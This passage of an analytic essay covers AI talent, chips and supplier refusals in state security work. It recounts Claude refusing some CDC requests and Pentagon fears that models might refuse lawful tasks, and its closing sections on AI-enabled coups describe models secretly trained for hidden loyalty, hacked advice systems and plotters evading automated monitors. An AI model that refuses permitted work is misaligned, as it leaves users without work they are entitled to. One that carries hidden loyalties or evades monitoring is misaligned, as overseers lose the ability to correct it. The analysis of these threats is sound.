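Better evidence comes from MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. Among the top fifth, the share who took their first degree in China rose from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, and the share working in China rose from 11% to 28%. Dividing the second share by the first gives a crude retention rate, which rose from 38% to 60%. The Hoover Institution found that more than half of the 201 researchers at DeepSeek had never studied or worked outside China.

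Beijing is now trying to stop its remaining AI specialists from leaving. In 2026 it began requiring some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials choose people by their importance to the country as well as their seniority. By September the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

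These rules may keep today's leading researchers in China but discourage the next generation from staying. A 25-year-old who expects to lose the freedom to travel at 35 has a reason to leave now. Researchers take years to train, so any such loss would hardly show before the 2030s.

Researchers who stay in China do not necessarily work for the PLA. CSET thinks the PLA publishes such detailed requests for AI systems partly to attract commercial suppliers from outside the traditional arms industry. Many of these projects allow only a few months, which is too little time to train an integrator from scratch, so the PLA has to hire companies that already employ integrators.

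Goldfarb and Lindsay question whether the PLA has the technical skill, flexibility and operational experience to use its AI well, which is a reason to doubt the PLA's hope that AI can make up for weak officers. Even if a company can deliver a targeting system in six months, the military using it still needs officers who know when to ignore it, and the company can't supply them.

### Russia's losses and America's recruits

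Many technical workers left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. In December of that year, its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said about 100,000 IT specialists had left during the year, or 10% of the staff of IT companies. He also said that 80% of them still worked for Russian companies from abroad.

If Shadayev was right, Russian companies lost only about 20,000 workers, or 2%. The army's loss was probably closer to the full 10% who left, because a secret weapons project can hardly employ people working remotely from Yerevan or Belgrade. Shadayev also had an interest in making the departures look harmless, and a headcount gives a junior web designer the same weight as a computer vision expert.

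When Russia called up 300,000 men in September 2022, it exempted many IT workers, partly to stop more from fleeing. Israel, by contrast, could bring its engineers into the army because most were willing to serve.

These losses have not kept AI out of Russian drones. Ding and Dafoe's comparison with submarines may explain why. Guidance for one type of drone is a narrow project that a small team can finish with foreign parts and published models. Spreading AI through logistics, intelligence, maintenance and planning would take many such teams, so emigration should hurt Russia more in those areas.

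The United States has far more AI specialists than its armed forces can attract. The Army fell 15,000 short of its overall recruitment goal of 60,000 in the 2022 financial year, but met a goal of 61,000 four months early in 2025. Most of those recruits take jobs such as infantry soldier, mechanic or clerk, so the totals are a poor guide to how well the Army recruits technical staff.

Small technical teams can be fragile. In April 2025 nearly all the staff resigned from the Defense Digital Service, which brought technologists into the Pentagon for urgent projects. The team had only about a dozen people by then, so the resignations did not affect recruitment totals, but a department can lose years of experience when such a team leaves.

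In June 2025 the Army made four current or former executives of Palantir, Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab part-time lieutenant colonels in the reserve. Later that year it created a career field for AI officers. The career field is likely to matter more, because four advisers cannot run a database or adapt a model for a brigade. But its officers will need several years to reach senior posts.

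Horowitz observed in 2018 that armies might have to rely on civilian firms because companies pay specialists more. The American government can do this more easily than most, since the firms are within its jurisdiction and it can offer them large contracts. But relying on firms makes it much more dependent on their cooperation than an army with its own engineers would be.

### Training drone crews

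Ukraine trains drone pilots at military centres, in private schools and within combat units. A basic course for FPV pilots usually lasts a few weeks, and pilots become much better with experience at the front. A school with 100 places and a four-week course could train 1,300 pilots a year. Three such schools could therefore train enough pilots in a year for the 3,600 crews in the earlier estimate.

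Ukraine has also reorganised its armed forces. In 2024 it created the Unmanned Systems Forces, a branch devoted to drones and ground robots. Robert Brovdi, who took command in 2025, was a grain trader before the war and built up his own drone unit during it. An army with a rigid career ladder would have struggled to promote him so quickly, and Horowitz's theory suggests that this flexibility was as valuable as the drones.

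Russia set up the Rubicon centre in 2024 to develop tactics, test equipment and train other units. Its crews also hunt Ukrainian drone pilots, which makes sense because Ukraine can replace a cheap drone within days but needs months to replace an experienced pilot. Both armies also need good pilots as instructors, which keeps those pilots away from the front while they teach.

AI guidance reduces the skill needed for the last few hundred metres of a flight, but crews still have to prepare the drone, find targets and deal with jamming. The guidance also creates work for integrators, who have to update the software when the enemy changes its camouflage or vehicles. Ukraine has an advantage in making these updates because it has many AI drone makers, and they are often close to the soldiers who use the drones.

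### How armed groups acquire drone skills

Armed groups need very few of the specialists in the table. They can use finished products, and they can recruit people who already fly drones, hire veterans or learn from an allied state. The Islamic State used small commercial drones in large numbers around Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Documents recovered there included purchase lists and standard forms for recording flights, which suggests that the group's administration contributed as much to its use of drones as any engineering talent did.

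Mexican cartels quickly learnt to attack with drones. Mexico's defence ministry counted five attacks with explosive-carrying drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first seven and a half months of 2023. The army may have become better at recording attacks, but the increase from five to 233 in two years is probably too large for that to explain all of it. The Jalisco New Generation Cartel has its own drone operators.

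War can also train people who later work for criminals. In 2025 the newsletter Intelligence Online reported that Ukrainian and Mexican officials were investigating whether cartel members had joined Ukraine's foreign volunteer units to learn to fly FPV drones. It remains unclear how many, if any, did so. Former soldiers who joined for other reasons could also take these skills home.

A state can lend specialists to a group. David Ignatius reported in the Washington Post in December 2024 that Ukrainian intelligence had sent about 20 drone operators and 150 drones to Syrian rebels a few weeks before they overthrew Bashar al-Assad. His sources thought the help played only a modest part in the victory. But 20 operators working as instructors could train several hundred pilots in a few months.

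Nearly all these examples involve people flying ordinary drones. They show that armed groups can find operators, but not that these groups can find integrators who could adapt target recognition to a new weapon. A group that wants AI guidance will probably buy it ready-made or get it from a friendly government.

### Whether people are scarcer than chips

Some specialists in military AI argue that talent is a tighter limit than computing. The table roughly compares the two by cost, using assumed rates of $250,000 a year for each specialist and $2 per chip-hour.

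| Project | Specialists | Cost of specialists | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a downloaded model to one task, using 64 chips for a year | 10 | $2.5 million | $1.1 million |
| Develop a model like DeepSeek-V3, using 2,048 chips for a year | 200 | $50 million | $36 million |
| Train a model the size of Grok 4 | 500 | $125 million | $700 million |

The staff numbers in the first and last rows are guesses, and the best researchers earn far more than $250,000. Even so, staff account for most of the cost of a small project but only a small part of the cost of the largest training runs. Most police and army projects are small, so the argument that talent is scarcer probably holds for them.

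States that had chips or specialists but not both are better evidence than prices, because price is not the same as availability. The United Arab Emirates has many chips and few specialists of its own. Its Technology Innovation Institute hired researchers from abroad and in 2023 released Falcon 180B, an open-weight language model trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Paying foreign researchers solved the shortage of specialists, at least for a civilian project. A secret police force would find it harder to trust a foreign team, and the team could leave.

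Unit 8200 before October 2023 is a closer comparison for coercive work. It could get computing power but lacked language-model experts, and its project made little progress for 11 months. The PLA has also obtained chips for many small projects but still relies on civilian firms to build the systems.

Ukraine, by contrast, has many software engineers and few accelerators, but small models and cheap modules were enough for its companies to put AI guidance into drones. Nobody expects those companies to train a rival to the leading language models, and more engineers would not change that.

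Skilled staff can partly make up for scarce chips. DeepSeek's researchers reduced the number of chips needed for a strong model, but they could not make Huawei's chips work for training.

A shortage of specialists is therefore what most limits most attempts to adapt AI to police work, intelligence or a particular weapon, while a shortage of chips limits the training of leading models and the constant use of large ones. A state short of integrators can cut the wait from years to weeks only if its companies already employ enough of them and it can hire or conscript them. A country without such companies would have to wait for its students to graduate, even if it bought more chips.

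## When suppliers and engineers refuse

A government that relies on companies for its AI can lose their help if their owners or engineers object to the work. How much this harms the government's efforts depends on what the companies can withdraw, whether the law lets them refuse, and how quickly the government can replace them.

A supplier that rents out storage and computing from its own data centres can disable a customer's account in minutes. A supplier that has installed its AI model on a closed military network may be unable to turn it off, and can then only withhold support and newer versions. Engineers can resign or refuse to work on a project, which may persuade their employer to drop it.

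A simple formula gives the time a government spends without a service:

gap = time needed to switch − notice the supplier gives, or zero if that comes out negative.

If an army needs seven months to switch suppliers, it goes without the service for seven months when its supplier leaves at once, and for one month when the supplier gives six months' notice. If a second supplier's system is already running, the army may lose only days of service. This calculation ignores the cost of switching and any difference in quality between the two systems.

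### The two uses that Anthropic excluded

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Google, OpenAI and xAI won agreements of the same size. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

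That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. In February its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble these into a picture of anyone's life before the law caught up. He thought today's models were too unreliable to control autonomous weapons, though he did not object to such weapons in principle.

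Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department, and gave the company three days to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. Scientific American reported that a senior official had already told Axios the government would "make sure they pay a price".

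Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to end all business with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

Rival laboratories were more willing to agree. Axios had reported a few days earlier that xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified work, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But it generally allowed "all lawful purposes", so its limits depended heavily on what the law already forbade. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater", but later apologised for the tone of his message (Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*).

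### Whether Anthropic could have disabled Claude

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, justified the designation in a memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain backdoors.

The government later dropped the backdoor claim. Anthropic gave the court unrebutted evidence that it cannot see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The ban on the two uses was only a contract clause. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken it.

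The Pentagon's remaining worry was that Anthropic could train future versions of Claude to refuse certain tasks. The government's evidence included a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

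Testing would probably reveal whether a new model refuses routine work, but it might miss a refusal that occurs only in a rare emergency. Any supplier's model could fail this way. The government conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are hard to inspect, and based its case against Anthropic on a loss of trust.

### Two rulings and the present position

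Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in a different court for each. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin in California struck down the designation under the first law. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, to say they were "very close" to a deal.

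On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law covers sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers manipulation by "any person". The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic had hostile intentions. It thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

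The Pentagon can therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but it cannot order those contractors to stop using Claude elsewhere. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

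### Seven months to replace Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Many of their staff probably used it as a general assistant, which is easy to replace.

The military took much longer. On March 5 it gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and its final deadline was September 30. After the appeals court's ruling, a spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" (MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). If the military met its deadline, the removal took about seven months, although Lin's temporary March order blocking the designation may have slowed it.

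The military seems to have lost very little during those months. It kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Amodei had offered to supply the models at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took. If Anthropic had been able and willing to cut off the military on February 27, the gap could have lasted up to seven months, though a desperate army would probably have switched faster and accepted a worse replacement.

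The Pentagon has not published what the switch cost or whether the replacements work as well. Some of the cost fell on contractors, whose trade associations told Lin's court of terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and products that companies had to redesign. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. That is at least 20 times the $100 million a year that its Pentagon agreement could bring in, so the threat to its other customers put far more pressure on the company than the loss of the agreement.

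The government may still want Anthropic's best cyber model. The NSA, America's signals intelligence agency, reportedly began using Mythos in the spring, and Michael has called the model "a separate national security moment". When CNBC asked him on November 20 whether the Pentagon still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities", a narrower claim than the spokesperson's. He also said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record does not support this as a description of the company's final position, which excluded only two uses.

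### Microsoft and Israel's recorded phone calls

Microsoft had more direct control over its customer because the recordings were on its own servers. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. The unit had designed the system to take in up to "a million calls an hour" from Gaza and the West Bank. Officers could play back and analyse the calls, and sources in the unit said the unit had used them to research bombing targets. The Guardian later put the collection at 8,000 terabytes, held in a data centre in the Netherlands.

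Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced on September 25 that the company had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians anywhere. The company had reviewed its own business records, without examining the stored files, and found evidence that supported parts of the press reports about the unit's use of its services. Its cybersecurity services for Israel and its other contracts with the military continued.

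Some Microsoft employees had campaigned against the Israeli contracts for over a year, and a group occupied Smith's office in August. Microsoft dismissed several of them. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting with prompting the review, so it is hard to tell how much the protests mattered.

The unit had probably already saved its recordings. According to the Guardian's sources, it moved them out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first report and about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. Over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, copying 8,000 terabytes would take

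8,000 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^11 bits per second = 640,000 seconds, or just over a week.

Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud service. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli army commented, so it is unclear whether the move took place. An Israeli official said Microsoft's decision did not damage the army's capabilities, but an official would say this even if it had. The unit may have had to rewrite software that relied on Microsoft's AI services, and nobody outside the unit knows how long any rewriting took.

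### Google and Project Maven

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against their company's work on Project Maven, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Palantir took over much of the work, and Microsoft and Amazon also won contracts. Google's nine months' notice gave the Pentagon time to find replacements, but it is unknown whether the change caused delays or extra costs. The project kept growing, and by 2025 the Pentagon had raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to almost $1.3 billion. That year Google also dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* treats the Anthropic dispute as a return of the same tensions.

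| Case | What the company withheld | Time to prepare | Known gap in service | Cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Work after the contract ended | 9 months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Some storage and AI services | About 7 weeks after the first report | None reported | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Permission for two uses | About 7 months | None reported | Unknown |

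Armies have good reason to hide any gaps these refusals left, so the table cannot prove that the refusals were harmless. But in all three cases the customer had time to prepare and other companies were willing to take the work. A refusal would probably do much more damage if it came without warning from the only company able to do the job.

### How governments can reduce their dependence

Governments can pay for a second supplier before they need one. If the main contract costs $100 million a year, a second of the same size would double the bill but could cut a seven-month gap in supply to a few weeks. The Pentagon partly did this in 2025 by signing agreements with four AI companies.

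Governments can also forbid refusal in the contract. The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported in October 2025 that Israel's $1.2 billion Project Nimbus cloud contract with Google and Amazon bars both companies from suspending service, even if Israel breaks their terms of use. If so, Amazon would have found it much harder than Microsoft to cut off Unit 8200. In January 2026, Hegseth similarly ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

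A state that owns its data centre doesn't have a cloud account that a company can close, but building a data centre and filling it with accelerators is slow and expensive. Storage is much cheaper. If disks cost $50 a terabyte, the disks for three copies of Unit 8200's recordings would cost $1.2 million, before servers and staff. The unit reportedly chose Azure because the army's own servers could not handle so much data, so it probably valued Microsoft's ability to expand quickly and process the calls more than the disk space.

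A government with its own chips can run an open-weight model, which no supplier can withdraw. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of the cost of watching every camera in a large country assumes a price low enough that the model could be open-weight. Anthropic's refusal could therefore deny the American government a better model for mass surveillance, but could not prevent the surveillance.

The government's harshest option is to compel a company that refuses. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders first. It fits chips and computing time fairly well because a company can deliver those to one customer before another. It is much less clear that the law could make a company retrain a model to do things it now refuses. The government has not used the Act against Anthropic, so no court has had to decide that question in this dispute. Engineers could also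 resign, which could be an obstacle at least until AI can do their jobs.

Punishing one supplier may also make others more obedient. Henderson warned that under the majority's ruling, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon. But fear of punishment could also drive some companies out of military work and leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers to switch between.

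### Whether companies should have a veto

There is a serious argument against letting companies limit what an elected government does. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a soldier may die because software is built not to carry out an order. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. A company may also judge badly. By his own account, Elon Musk refused in 2022 to switch on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Ukraine's elected government was fighting an invasion and had no comparable service.

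Anthropic's defenders can reply that refusing to sell something for a particular use is not a veto if the government can buy it elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it change supplier. Lin also held that the department was free to choose another company, but she objected to the punishment. The fact that a use is lawful is also a weaker argument than Thayer suggests if the law was written before anyone could cheaply combine millions of purchased records. Congress could update the law by banning mass domestic surveillance with AI, which would hold every supplier and agency to the same rule.

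A company with many rivals has little power to overrule a government by refusing to supply it, but its refusal also does little to protect the public. A sole supplier could stop an abusive programme, but it could also stop a legitimate one, and voters would have no say in its decision.

### Where companies cannot openly refuse

Chinese companies are much less free to object. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work. A company that published a list of uses it would not allow the PLA to make of its products, then sued the defence ministry for retaliating, would be unlikely to survive as an independent business.

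A company can still resist quietly by declining to bid for a military contract or assigning its weaker engineers to one. The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Regulators stopped Alibaba's affiliate Ant from listing on the stock market in November 2020 and then made it restructure. The companies' resistance did not last, but it may have delayed the state by a year or more.

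Russia removed a reluctant owner within months. Pavel Durov, founder of the social network VKontakte, said that in December 2013 the security service demanded data on the organisers of Ukrainian protest groups and that he refused. By the following April he had sold his shares, lost his post and left the country, and Kremlin allies controlled the network. Engineers in such a state can still refuse by emigrating, as many Russians did in 2022. Their departure can leave a weapons project short of skilled people, but it will not stop a surveillance system that their former colleagues can keep running.

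## When AI does the specialists' work

Engineers who resign or emigrate can hold up a government only while it needs them. If an AI model could do their jobs, the government could copy the model in minutes instead of waiting years for graduates. Its technical work would then be limited by the chips available to run the copies, rather than by the number of engineers.

### Turning chips into workers

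The number of AI workers that a data centre can run at once is

workers = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per worker.

A worker here is one running copy of a model that plans a task, writes code or text and uses software tools. Developers call such a system an agent. Suppose a government has 10,000 accelerators, each as fast as an H100, and runs a model the size of DeepSeek-V3. The arithmetic alone would allow each chip about 5,400 tokens a second, but writing is slower than reading, so assume 1,000. If each worker gets through 50 tokens a second, or about 37 words, the government can run

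10,000 × 1,000 ÷ 50 = 200,000 workers.

An agent can run for all 8,760 hours of the year, while a full-time employee works about 1,700. The 200,000 agents would therefore run for about as many hours as a million full-time employees work. Other reasonable assumptions give very different totals.

| Assumed use of 10,000 chips | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per worker | Workers at once |
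|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, slow workers | 5,000 | 20 | 2.5 million |
| Model the size of DeepSeek-V3 | 1,000 | 50 | 200,000 |
| Leading model, long documents | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that monitoring the agents can use about 20% as much computing power as the work being checked, which would reduce the 200,000 to about 167,000.

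OpenAI's spending suggests a much lower number. In October its median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. That is about $53 per hour of agent work. If all of that money paid for chips at $2 per chip-hour, each agent would occupy 26 chips, and 10,000 chips would run only 380 agents.

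That is probably far too low, because a list price also covers research, staff and any profit. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at once on its main internal platform in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At 26 chips each, they would have occupied 790,000 chips, or nearly 5% of the world's stock, which is hard to believe for one company's internal work.

The earlier estimate was that 20 police or army projects would need 160 integrators. To replace them with AI, a state would need eight chips on the DeepSeek-V3 assumptions but about 4,200 at OpenAI's prices. This uncertainty matters because an embargo might well stop a state from getting 4,200 chips, but could hardly stop it from getting eight.

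### How a small group might seize power

A dictator can't arrest or shoot many people by himself, and soldiers can stop a coup by refusing orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove the need for other people's cooperation. Robots could replace soldiers, and software could replace officials. After a coup, AI workers could keep the economy running during a general strike. The new ruler could replace even the allies who had helped him take power.

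A head of state might insist on military AI that obeys him alone, perhaps during a war when nobody has time to object. The head of an AI company might secretly have its models trained to serve him, and each generation of models could train the same hidden loyalty into the next until the AI in the army's weapons had it too. Or a few people might keep the best models to themselves and use them to design weapons, break into military networks or plan a political campaign.

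Some of these routes don't need robots. Davidson and colleagues point out that more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and they expect AI to help with coups like these too. Elected leaders could also use it to dismantle the checks on their power. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce the law against his opponents but not his friends.

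All this assumes the kind of AI that Davidson and colleagues consider, which surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyber attack, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that such AI would have to be far more capable than anything available in April 2025. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

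They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of such a system. They start from a projection by Epoch AI that the largest company will then have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, which could do about 10^23 useful operations a second. Estimates of the computing done by a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between

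10^23 ÷ 10^17 = 1 million copies and 10^23 ÷ 10^13 = 10 billion copies.

Davidson and colleagues find the upper end more plausible. The token formula gives similar numbers for 100 million chips, with two billion workers under the DeepSeek-V3 assumptions and 3.8 million at OpenAI's prices.

Whether one company will have 100 million H100-equivalents is less certain. If the world's stock keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will reach about two billion in four years, and the company would need 5% of it. If the memory shortage cut growth to twofold a year, the company would need more than a third. But even 10 million would be enough for 100,000 copies at the bottom of the range. The number of copies is therefore easier to accept than the claim that each would be as good as a top expert. That claim matters because adding copies doesn't help with a task that none of them can do.

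### What the AI companies report

Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements of how much of their own research AI now does. Anthropic uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and did none of it at AL5.

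People can quickly become the bottleneck in such a system. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code already is one at Anthropic, although the company imagines firms in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more. If the 26% that Claude leads took no human time at all, and people got no help with the rest, the work would go only

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast.

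OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, il tirocinante di ricerca AI è realtà*.

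The agents have improved since then. The table shows the share of tasks they completed on their own, using figures from the November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* and from iXBT.

| Work at OpenAI | Success without help |
|---|---|
| All tasks of two to four hours | 46% in October, 23% in March |
| All tasks of four to eight hours | 35% in October, 13% in March |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
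| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

A success rate of 35% is too low for a long project without supervision. If a project consists of ten such tasks and the failures are independent, agents would finish it unaided about once in 36,000 attempts. Extra chips can help by allowing more attempts at each task, and three independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to 73%. But somebody still has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Failure is easy to spot when a program crashes and much harder to spot when an agent lists the wrong people as suspects.

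The agents seem to be replacing assistants faster than they are replacing senior researchers. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers in an internal poll preferred the company's newest model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. Yet researchers credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. Some who worked on the newest one, GPT-6.2 Astra, had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage for long.

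Both companies measured their own work, and outsiders can't yet check the results. Each has a reason to look advanced to investors. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to AI, so better models may not account for all of the rise in success rates. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which could make its future figures more credible.

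Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on an earlier claim that Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive. It also disputes Anthropic's estimate that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would take an improvement about ten times as large as the one the company observed. The author guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. If he is right, even moderate productivity gains could bring expert-level AI much sooner than Anthropic's estimate implies.

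Models do better on independent tests than in OpenAI's records. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can handle. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person that long. OpenAI's agents succeed less often on much shorter tasks. Test tasks have clear instructions and definite scoring, and a company's daily work often has neither. Police and army projects are probably closer to daily work.

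### What agents would do for a ministry

The AI companies' agents work beside some of the best engineers in the world, who can correct them. A ministry with few engineers would get less out of the same model. If each specialist has a days of agent work for every day of his own, and a day of agent work is worth a share v of a specialist's day, the number of specialists needed is

original number ÷ (1 + a × v).

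In the 160-integrator example, suppose each person again has OpenAI's 5.7 agent-days. If v is 0.35, a guess based on the success rate on longer tasks, the ministry needs only 53 people. At $2,400 per person per working day, the agents would cost about $32 million a year, compared with $27 million for the 107 people they replace. Agents at list price may therefore save no money, but a government that can't find 160 integrators at any salary could still want them.

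The formula assumes that people direct the work, so under it AI gives no help to a ministry with no specialists. AI therefore helps most where there is already a small skilled team. It could let an army finish in a year work that would otherwise have waited for the next class of graduates.

As AI does more of this work, chips become more important even for small projects. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that computing power could limit research more as other bottlenecks shrink. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Supply may not keep up, since Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 finding that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity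 to produce them.

### Soldiers, witnesses and disobedient models

Even AI that did the specialists' work perfectly could not occupy a parliament. A plotter would still need soldiers or machines for that, and today's ground robots are too few and too clumsy to replace soldiers. Davidson and colleagues reply that the plotter needs only a small part of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces did not intervene. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed Davidson for its podcast, estimates that perhaps only 10,000 obedient military drones would be enough for a coup.

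Ukraine flew almost 12,000 drone missions a day in April 2026 without defeating Russia's army, so 10,000 drones could not overpower a large force that fights back. The estimate makes sense only if most of the army stays in its barracks. Davidson and colleagues suggest that AI could also help keep it there, for example by hacking an advice system that officers rely on and using it to tell them all that the coup has already succeeded. But soldiers sometimes stand aside in a coup because they don't want to shoot their comrades, and they might not hesitate to shoot at machines.

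Davidson and colleagues also consider a company or official secretly building a robot army. They think this could become possible once AI can run factories without human workers. Nobody can run such factories today, and a conventional one would have hundreds of workers who might talk.

A large data centre is also hard to hide, and other people build, supply and operate it. But a company's chief executive would only have to hide what some of the chips are doing. Davidson and colleagues expect senior figures to be able to direct computing power to their own projects and to demand models without the usual restrictions. An extra 300 agents would add only 1% to the 30,000 that Anthropic already runs.

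Anthropic's monitoring makes this harder. An automated system checks every action before an agent carries it out, and another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. A plotter who controlled the automated checks would have very few people to deceive, which is why Davidson and colleagues want security that works even against a company's most senior executives. They also recommend requiring several people to approve large uses of computing power.

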